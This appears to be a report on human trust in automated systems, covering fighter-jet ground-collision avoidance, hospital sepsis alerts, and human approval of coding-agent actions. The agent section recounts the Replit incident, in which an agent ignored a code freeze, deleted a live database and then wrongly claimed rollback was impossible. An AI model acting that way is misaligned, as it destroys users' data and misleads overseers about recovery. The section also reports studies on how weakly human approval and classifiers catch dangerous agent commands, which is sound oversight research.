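A larger survey covered 142 active-duty F-16 pilots shortly after the system entered service. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* uses it to test a standard theory that people's uptake of a technology depends mainly on how useful they think it is and how easy they find it to use. The sample is nearly ten times as large as in the test-pilot interviews, so the survey is better suited to finding patterns in attitudes, but it does not record what any of the pilots did with the switch.

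Reliance on Auto-GCAS is unusually hard to observe. A driver who left the port tractor's automatic mode on was relying on it, but a pilot should leave Auto-GCAS on and fly as though it were not there. Switching it off without good reason shows too little reliance. If a pilot leaves it on and starts to fly lower, that is too much reliance, but the switch position does not distinguish this pilot from a careful one.

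An implementation team would therefore need to record at least how often pilots turn the system off and how close they fly to the ground before and after they get it. The comparison of heights needs to cover similar missions, since a squadron may fly lower because its orders have changed. The system's records cover each automatic recovery, which helps engineers find nuisance activations, but they would not show a pilot who dives low every day and always pulls up by hand with half a second to spare.

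Interviews are still the better way to learn why a pilot has switched something off, and they revealed the false rumours and the chevron dispute, which flight recorders would not have captured. But without behavioural data, the conclusion that pilots trust the system appropriately is based largely on what the pilots themselves said.

### The record of saves

The official count has risen slowly. The Air Force Research Laboratory once reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed case in July 2020. Its later, undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The most recent figure, from the manufacturer, is 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, which the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения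 с землей* (2026). The pilots outnumber the aircraft because some F-16s carry two people.

The same speech announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s. After losing an F-16V at sea in January 2026, Taiwan wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster installation, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers. Air forces that once had to be persuaded to adopt the system now ask for it, but a government's decision to buy it does not show whether pilots leave it switched on.

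Deciding what counts as a save takes judgement, because investigators have to work out what the pilot would have done without help. The F-22, a different fighter, has a different version of the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits that version with three saves, while Lockheed Martin claims only one. The company's count is lower than its customer's partly because different offices in the Department of Defense had reached different conclusions.

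Twelve saved aircraft are strong evidence that the system can work, but weak evidence of how often it does. The 98 per cent figure comes from studying past accidents. Even if pilots had needed Auto-GCAS 12 times and it had worked every time, the rule of thumb for error-free trials would only support a claim that it fails less than about a quarter of the time. The count also leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. And if a pilot dived lower than usual because Auto-GCAS was on, and the system then pulled the aircraft out, the incident would count as a save.

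## A sepsis warning system in a hospital emergency department

Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, monitors every adult in the emergency department and issues warnings without a person directing it. It cannot treat patients. Doctors decide whether a warning is right and what to do about it. The program has much less autonomy than Auto-GCAS, but it is worth studying because few implementation teams have documented their work so fully. The developers published several accounts and asked Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist with separate funding, to observe and interview the staff.

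Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can lead to organ failure. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) calls it the leading cause of death among inpatients in US hospitals, and reports that about one in five patients admitted to Duke develop it and about one in ten of those die during their stay. Standard treatment includes antibiotics, blood cultures and a lactate test within three hours. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that before the warning system was launched, only 51 per cent of patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department received all three in time.

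An earlier automatic warning program at the hospital put pop-up messages into electronic patient records, more than 100 a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of them. Clinicians use the term "alert fatigue" when people receive so many useless alerts that they start to dismiss the useful ones as well. Work on the new system began in 2016, and it went live on 5 November 2018.

### From a risk score to a telephone call

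Every hour, a deep-learning model estimates how likely each patient is to meet the team's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. The team trained the model on about 42,000 past hospital stays. It bases its estimates on each patient's earlier illnesses, vital signs, test results and the drugs they have received. A separate set of rules checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria.

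A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team carries a tablet that shows the results. These nurses have critical-care experience and attend to urgent cases throughout the hospital. Each patient has a coloured card, which is black if the patient meets the criteria, red if the risk score is above 60 per cent, and orange or yellow if it is lower. For every black or red card, the nurse telephones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for that patient. The nurse is not allowed to diagnose sepsis. If the doctor decides to treat it, the nurse moves the card to another list and checks that each step of the treatment happens. The doctors never see the tablet, so they learn of Sepsis Watch's results only through the nurse's calls.

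On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and 7 more were at high risk. At the threshold for a red card, the model was right about one time in five. If that rate holds for each patient, only one or two of the day's seven red cards belonged to someone who would develop sepsis. A nurse who read a score above 60 per cent as the patient's chance of sepsis would therefore over-trust the model, overestimating the risk by a factor of at least three. The designers replaced the numerical scale with colours to make the display easier to read, which also made this mistake less likely.

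As with the fighters' ground warnings, the system may still be worth using with four false alarms for every real one, but doctors have to stop what they are doing for each alarm.

### Trouble on the telephone

Before the launch, the rapid response nurses had hardly dealt with the emergency doctors. Now they had to phone the doctors about the doctors' own patients. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors in early 2019. One nurse recalled doctors asking who she was and whether the call was about a lawsuit. Some doctors feared that if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis, the record of the call would expose them to a malpractice claim. In Lee and See's terms, these doubts concerned purpose rather than performance. The nurses were reluctant to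 press a point with a senior doctor they had never met.

Doctors also wanted to know why the program had flagged a patient. Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nurses, told WIRED (*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, 2020) that she had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm".

The developers had expected the model's output to come without an explanation and had accepted this. They argued that nobody fully understands what causes sepsis, that the treatment is much the same whatever the cause, and that doctors already act on laboratory tests whose workings they could not describe. The comparison is partly fair, but regulators vouch for those tests and doctors have years of experience with them. A doctor also has to justify a decision to colleagues and to the patient, and the program's output alone is a poor justification. Sendak and colleagues similarly concluded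 after the launch that a model's output may not need an explanation but a clinical decision does, and that someone has to do the work of getting from the output to the decision.

Staff who got no explanation of the program made up their own. Elish found a nurse who believed that it searched medical records for keywords, which it does not do, and a doctor who advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. The doctor's belief is more dangerous because it gives people a reason to stop checking. Sendak and colleagues say that staff may have trusted the program too much at first and adjusted later, but they publish no measurements of this.

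Most of the doctors Sandhu interviewed trusted the program too little, if they misjudged it at all. It flagged patients whose vital signs were stable, and doctors who examined them saw no reason to act. Nurses replied that the purpose was to act before patients became unstable. The doctors had better grounds for some of their other complaints. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without receiving a call about them, and had received calls about patients who turned out to have flare-ups of lung disease.

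Another doctor had noticed that a call would come about an hour after he or she ordered blood cultures. Doctors order cultures when they suspect an infection, so the call told this doctor nothing new. The order could plausibly have prompted the call, because the model used information about what doctors had ordered and given, as well as patients' own measurements. Sendak and colleagues explain in their implementation study that they included this information because it improved the model's predictions. It did so partly, no doubt, because doctors' suspicions are informative, but it also made some of the warnings redundant.

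Timing made this worse, because a call was useful only after the doctor had examined the patient and before the doctor had thought of sepsis. This left little time, as with the F-16 pilots' nuisance budget. Half of the department's sepsis patients met the criteria within two hours of arriving.

The nurses trusted Sepsis Watch considerably more than the doctors did. They received weekly figures on its performance, and some later saw patients the tablet had flagged arrive in intensive care. The doctors mostly got interruptions, and several asked to hear about cases they had missed and the program had caught, which would have given them the evidence the nurses already had. The choice of interviewees may explain part of the difference, since three of the eight nurses had helped develop the program, compared with one of the seven doctors.

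### What the team had planned

Because the pop-ups had failed, the team expected trouble and put much of its response to these problems in place before the first call.

Front-line doctors proposed the project, chose the data the model would use and reviewed patient charts to set the threshold for a red card. For three months before the launch, the program ran silently on live data, and clinical leaders examined 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. They also agreed to limit high-risk alerts to about four an hour, which they thought one nurse could handle. This involvement seems to have worked best for those who took part. Two emergency doctors joined the team, but most of their colleagues heard about Sepsis Watch through staff meetings and email, and in the first weeks many did not know what the calls were for.

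The team also planned for a nurse to screen the alerts, which spared doctors the pop-ups. Doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that they were less likely to ignore a person than a message on a screen, though one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". The team had replaced the problem of too many alerts with one of hierarchy and interruption. That was probably a good exchange, since a nurse, unlike a pop-up, can learn when not to call.

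The team was also careful about professional authority, calling Sepsis Watch a "tool" and keeping the term "artificial intelligence" out of every presentation. This may have calmed staff's fears of being replaced, but it can't have helped them understand how the program worked.

A one-page sheet called "Model Facts", laid out like a medicine label, describes the model in plain terms. It covers what the model predicts and which patients the team tested it on, warns against using it in intensive care or as a diagnosis, and notes that the model gives no reasons for its scores. It also instructs hospitals to stop using the model if staff raise concerns or its performance deteriorates. It reports accuracy as the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5,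 and the model scored 0.88 on older records and 0.94 on visits from 2018. This measure is useful for comparing models, but a nurse cannot use it to work out how many calls will be needless. The published version of the sheet mentions an event in July 2019, so staff cannot have had it in that form during the difficult first months.

To gather feedback, the team put a two-minute survey on the tablet, trained nurses one to one during their shifts and set up a monthly committee of senior nurses, doctors and managers. These channels led to changes. At first, nurses who wanted to check on treatment rang a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on; the committee had them ring the bedside nurse directly. A second version of the display, introduced in January 2019, had more room for comments. The most irritating calls were those made when the doctor had already ruled out sepsis or begun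 treatment. The team stopped requiring them, but only after some months and after interviewing the doctors.

The developers also monitored the program, under the motto "we built it, we own it". A screen in their office showed the live application, and they tracked the daily averages of the data going in and the scores coming out. This could reveal a broken data feed, but not whether a doctor had stopped responding to the warnings. The weekly reports to the committee could indicate that problem indirectly, because they recorded how long patients' cards stayed on the first list before a nurse moved them. A nurse could move a card only after speaking to the doctor, so a rise in that time might mean that nurses were putting off the calls or that doctors were not answering. An outside safety board oversaw the pilot, and the clinicians discussed in advance whether to switch the program off if care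 did not improve.

### What the nurses worked out for themselves

Under the original procedure, nurses telephoned the doctor when they saw a red card. They found that this went badly, so they began reading the notes in the patient's full record before calling, so that they could discuss the case when the doctor asked questions. They could not explain why the model had produced its score, but they could say, for example, that the patient had a cough and a high lactate reading, which was usually what the doctor needed to know.

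They also learned to avoid calling at the end of a shift, to group several patients from one part of the department into a single conversation, and to start by asking whether it was a good time. Some kept notes on their own paper form, and the team later added some of the form's functions to the display.

Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, call this repair work. In their account, a new system breaks some of the relationships and habits that an organisation relies on, and somebody has to repair them before the system can work as its designers intended. At Duke, nurses did most of this work on top of their other duties. Elish and Watkins argue that organisations tend to overlook and undervalue it, partly because they reserve the word "innovation" for the people who build the technology.

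Noticing this work also matters in practice, because managers who believe that the model and the official procedure produced the results may copy only those to another hospital and leave out the chart reading and tactful phone calls. The Duke team did notice it. Chart reading was an official step by the time Sandhu and colleagues described the procedure in 2020, and Mark Sendak, one of the project's leaders, told WIRED that the team had rewritten its training and documentation after hearing from the nurses.

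But improvisation also led to delays. Some nurses felt uneasy about calling when the record contained little information, so they waited for more test results. Waiting made the conversation better but used up some of the early warning the model was meant to provide. Sandhu and colleagues recommend planning for these delays when training staff and designing the work.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Most hospitals do not build their own sepsis model and cannot have its developers on site. Many in the United States use one from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

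Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Its area under the curve was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025), a review, reports that the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and that 12 per cent of its alerts were right. These figures matter more on a ward than the area under the curve. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of stays, so the model raised an alert in roughly one stay out of five.

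Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers said the company's analysis was not wrong. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had defined sepsis by hospital billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Much like the drivers at the port, the hospitals had received an accurate figure from their supplier that did not answer their question. A hospital could have found this out by testing the model on its own patients before switching on the alerts.

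In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found it better than the first version at every site. To compare the sites, the study set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

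| Health system | Area under the curve | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged visits that involved sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The third column shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases that its own threshold of 14 catches. The results leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases.

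Even the improved model produces many false alarms, and the rate depends on the counting method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this second version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. Using only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, as researchers commonly do, gave an area under the curve of 0.86, and about one warning in seven was right. Counting every score separately gave an area of 0.62, and about one warning in 25 was right. The first method suits a hospital that raises a single alert per patient and then has a nurse follow the case. A doctor who gets a new alert each time the score is high will see a false alarm rate closer to the second result, and may reasonably conclude that the published accuracy was exaggerated.

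As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 still used the original.

### Whether such systems improve care

Duke University's trial registration, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists 32,003 participants between November 2018 and July 2019, but Duke appears not to have published the outcome. Sarro's impression was that care improved. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, credits the program with improvements, but the figure it cites as support, that 62 per cent of patients received antibiotics within three hours, is from before the launch.

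Evidence from other hospitals is mixed but on the whole encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviewed four studies of sepsis alerts, all of which found quicker or more complete treatment. In one of the two randomised studies, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In the other, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60 to 68 per cent. A different randomised trial, described in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), found almost no difference. Hospital staff who could see an alert for septic shock gave early treatment in 39.0 per cent of cases, against 38.9 per cent without it.

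The evidence on survival comes from weaker study designs. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared sepsis deaths at two emergency departments before and after a model was introduced. In-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, but other changes over the same period may have contributed. In a study of a system called TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not, but a department too busy to respond to alerts may also have provided worse care in other ways.

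None of these studies isolates the effect of an implementation team's work, because each compares a package of model, alert and staff response with no package. Boussina and colleagues' study hints that communication between staff matters, because patients got antibiotics sooner in the cases (about 55 per cent) where nurses said they had told the doctor of their concern. But those conversations were not assigned at random, and nurses may have spoken up about the patients who looked most ill. Another study in the 2026 review examined an alert for patients getting worse from any cause, which prompted a nurse and a doctor to confer. It compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who should be about equally ill, and found that 10.4 percentage points fewer of those above it needed an escalation of care. This is better evidence that the package works, but it cannot separate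 the effect of the alert from that of the conversation.

To separate them, researchers would have to give several hospitals the same model and randomly choose which ones also got the trained nurses, feedback meetings and reports to doctors. The answer would be useful because that work takes a lot of staff time. Duke's staff spent about 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch, not counting students and trainees.

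## Software agents and the people who approve their actions

Sepsis Watch issues a warning and leaves the treatment to a doctor, whereas a coding agent does the work itself, and a person either decides whether to allow each step or checks the result afterwards. Such an agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor and a command line, in a loop until the task is finished. Software developers adopted agents before most other professions, so much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming.

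### How an agent asks for permission

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent reads some files, edits one and runs the tests. Before any step that changes something, the software around the model can pause, show the developer the proposed command and wait for them to approve or reject it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such a policy for a system that runs scientific computing jobs. The agent may read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it needs approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory or submit a job. Some products also let the user amend the proposed action or attach a comment, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

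Automatic approval lets an agent act without asking the user. In the simplest version, nothing checks the agent's actions. In a newer version, a separate program called a classifier examines each action and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user has to trust the classifier as well as the agent.

Approving every step becomes impractical on long tasks. An agent that works for four hours and needs permission every two minutes will make 120 requests. A developer who takes 20 seconds over each will spend 40 minutes reading them, and the gaps between requests are too short for any other serious work. If the developer does something else and takes five minutes to notice each request, the waiting adds ten hours to the task.

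The requests may also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a script may show only the script's name, so the user doesn't know what the script will do. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290. The study notes that some users turn it on because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session.

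### What changes as users gain experience

The largest set of usage data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. The median turn is 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

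The rise in automatic approval could reflect growing over-trust, as people may stop looking after hundreds of successful sessions. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that experienced users grant agents much more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

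The interruption rate supports Anthropic's explanation only weakly. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing one, so interruptions might rise simply because users who no longer approve each step have lost that option. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. About a third supplied missing context or a correction, but in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The experienced users may also be unusual. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

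Settling the matter would require knowing whether experienced users stop the agent when it is about to do damage. A later experiment, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), comes closer to testing this. The company paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

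In this experiment, human approval added almost nothing to the automatic check. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have caught 943 commands instead of 937, and 110 would still have got through.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real developers may do better. Still, the result casts doubt on both explanations' assumption that people who approved each step were checking it. If users catch only one dangerous command in seven, they lose little protection by switching to automatic approval. They may already have been over-trusting the agent when they were approving each step themselves.

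Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This alone doesn't show that users are careless, since a careful user would approve 97 per cent if 97 per cent were harmless. But it may help explain why attention fades. As with the F-16's ground warnings, people who have seen a long run of harmless requests expect the next one to be harmless too. By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are no doubt matters of taste, but people seem more willing to question a single plan than a long series of commands.

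All these figures come from Anthropic's studies of its own product, and its own model did much of the classifying in the February study. Anthropic used the August results to justify making checked automatic approval the default on most of its plans, a change it also promotes as a way to get more work done. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Evidence from outside the company

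Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions about approval, mostly by asking people what they do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This is a serious gap because an action can do harm that never appears in the code, such as deleting data.

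Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Perhaps the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and get more approval requests. Whatever the reason, a team probably can't rely on stories of past incidents to make people review actions closely.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue. If a product offers "don't ask again" after the tenth approval, a user could set a permanent rule only because they are tired.

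*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that people wrote in advance with approval of each action and with automated review, in an experiment where 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Salerno and colleagues report that the participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and that a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

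According to all of these studies, a person's approval is weak evidence that anyone has checked the action. The studies don't settle whether experienced users intervene well once they stop approving every step.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted his live database anyway.

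Lemkin had assumed that his instructions would block the agent from making changes. Instructions influence what a language model does, but nothing in Replit's system stopped the agent from running the deletion during the freeze. If the software had required Lemkin's approval, the agent would have had to wait for his answer, though a tired user might have said yes.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. He tried one, and it worked, according to his posts in LatestLY. The product's description of the feature might not have reassured him, because the wording The Stack quotes includes database changes but refers to the "development environment", and he had lost live data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could recover.

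News reports emphasised the agent's apparent confessions. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. Statements that a model generates in reply to a user's questions are poor evidence of why it ran a command, and this agent had just been wrong about the backups. A team investigating an incident like this should start from the record of commands and the state of the database.

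Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, answered publicly within two days, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. According to Fortune (2025), he announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a "planning-only" mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them.

Separating the databases was the most important change, because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction. It doesn't make the agent follow instructions in general or report accurately. Planning-only mode protects only the people who turn it on, and they must eventually turn it off to get anything built. Better rollback helps users who know it is there, but Lemkin's agent had told him rollback would not work. A recovery screen that gets its information from the backup system instead of the agent would address that problem more directly.

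California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Lemkin wrote he would never trust Replit again. His complaint was partly about performance, which the company could fix in a weekend. But he also objected that the agent had ignored explicit orders and misinformed him, which between people would count against someone's integrity.

### How much checking people can sustain

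Developers who stop approving individual actions can still review the finished code. They usually do this on a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague examines before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with the help of AI, and the company met it in the tenth month.

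| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. If the share of pull requests with comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent, the number with comments grew by a factor of about 1.7, or about 1.1 per reviewer. Approvals without comment about doubled per reviewer. He and his colleagues found the same pattern in the median reviewer, who commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and they absorbed the extra work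 by approving more of it without comment.

Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the missing comments do not prove neglect. Quality did not visibly suffer either. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. If the code was as good as before, the reviewers were right to spend less time on it. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet, and people who review less code will notice fewer. Reviewers who stop reading code may not see it get worse, much as the port's drivers could not see their tractor improve.

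Open-source projects show a similar decline, though part of it may have other causes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For a group of contributors the study calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. These contributors therefore already worked with less review than others before the decline.

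The company in the first study had unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories, which makes it a favourable case for AI. He and colleagues recommend that organisations set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. The company's only public target was for output.

### People as handlers

If people cannot approve every action or read all the results, they need another basis for deciding when to let a system work alone. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026), a philosopher writing mainly about military AI, proposes familiarity. Wood argues that people working with opaque autonomous systems should think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs, rather than as users of a tool.

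A dog handler cannot see how the dog thinks, and the dog sometimes disobeys, but the handler trusts it after long experience of what it does well and what unsettles it. Wood points out that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave the way they do. He thinks that explanations from a machine may help, but that they can also create false security and are useful only to someone who already has grounds to trust them.

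The future handler would join the work while engineers are still training the system. They would learn what data it trains on, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it into making more. In the field, the handler would decide when to let the system act on its own and would answer for the outcome. Afterwards, they would help to diagnose faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood argues that this arrangement makes it clear who is responsible when an autonomous system does harm. It would also suit the pilots who told Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard that their trust depended on their own ability to cope.

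Wood acknowledges that a fault in networked software can spread to many machines at once, whereas a dog's mistake affects one place. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines, like the soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the program and treating the machine that carries it as replaceable, but expects the balance to remain difficult. The proposal is also only a sketch and has not been trialled.

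Software agents, unlike dogs, can also change after people have learned their habits. During the study by He and colleagues, three new versions of the underlying model came out between September 2025 and February 2026. A developer who had learned the first version's habits would have had to relearn them twice in five months, perhaps without being told exactly when the model changed. Customers also can't attend a commercial model's training, but they can try to make it fail on a copy of their own code before giving it real work.

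Familiarity may also make people less attentive. The testers in Anthropic's experiment got worse at spotting danger as the session went on, and the engineer who treated underwater vehicles like dogs expected too much of them. Wood's handlers would have an advantage over ordinary users because they would deliberately look for failures. This deliberate search seems the most useful part of the proposal, and a team could adopt it without the rest.

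### What to look for in usage logs

Logs of approvals and interruptions show how much people rely on an agent. To detect over-trust, a team has to compare these logs with a record of how well the agent performed. This is technically possible, since Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined usage data from Claude Code with records from GitHub, a site where developers store and review code.

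Overall averages can hide the problem, as they did at the port, so the team should examine each kind of action separately. In this invented example, the team compares two months.

| Kind of action | Harmful actions per 1,000 | Easy to undo? | Automatic approval in March | Automatic approval in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing project files | 2 | Yes | 40% | 80% |
| Installing software | 10 | Usually | 30% | 70% |
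| Changing a live database | 10 | No | 5% | 45% |

Approving more file edits automatically is probably sensible, since mistakes are rare and easy to reverse. But automatic approval rose by the same 40 percentage points for every kind of action, which suggests that people have stopped distinguishing between them. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has poor resolution. The team could go back to requiring a person's approval for database changes and keep the current rules for file edits.

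Where people still approve actions by hand, the team can check whether they refuse fewer requests as a session goes on and whether they answer long requests as quickly as short ones. It should also record whether people interrupted the agent before or after the damage was done. In code review, it can track the share of changes in each part of the program that receive a human comment, to find code that nobody reads any more. These figures would stop being useful if they became targets, because reviewers can easily add an empty comment or wait ten seconds before clicking.

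Real disasters are too rare to show whether people are checking, so the best measure is probably a planted request like the one in Anthropic's experiment. It displays a dangerous command but never runs it. If 20 developers each received one planted request a week, a team would collect about 80 results a month, enough to notice if the share refused fell from a half to a quarter. The team should tell developers that such tests take place. Developers may then read real requests more carefully, which would make the work safer but the results less typical of ordinary use.

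## Convincing regulators before launch

The supplier of a coding agent can change the underlying model without asking anyone. A manufacturer of medical software often needs permission first, and a company that makes cars for the United States must certify that its cars meet federal safety standards. In both industries, officials must decide how far to rely on the developer's own evidence, usually before the system has had many users.

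### Four interviews about medical software

*Responsibility and Regulation* (McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) examines how medical devices that use machine learning gain regulatory approval, drawing on four hour-long interviews. Two were with a software specialist at a medical-device regulator, and two were with three members of a manufacturer's development team who had already brought to market a feature that helps clinicians classify images. A non-disclosure agreement kept the product's name and exact function out of the paper. The interviewees can explain where the approval process causes difficulty, though four people from two organisations are too few to represent the industry.

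The developer starts with an intended-use statement, which sets out what the device is for. The regulator's specialist warned that a developer who claimed to monitor "all aspects of diabetes" would need 20 years to collect enough evidence. A narrower claim is easier to support because, like a narrower operational design domain for a self-driving vehicle, it covers fewer situations. The claim also affects how clinicians receive the product. The manufacturer's team leader said that machine-learning developers had come into medicine suggesting that their systems could replace doctors, which was "not the right way to enter the market".

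The device's intended use helps determine its risk class. Tongue depressors are in Class I, X-ray equipment in Class II and pacemakers in Class III. According to the team leader, the biggest increase in paperwork comes in moving from Class I to Class II. Regulators often classify a device by comparing it with earlier products, which is difficult when nothing like it exists. A new program may also fall into several classes, in which case its developer has to meet the requirements of the highest.

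The classification rules cover automation only in broad terms, such as whether a device informs treatment or drives it. Sepsis Watch only informs treatment. But if doctors accepted nearly every suggestion from such a program, as users of coding agents accept nearly every permission request, the program would in effect drive treatment. A regulator cannot tell from the intended-use statement whether this will happen.

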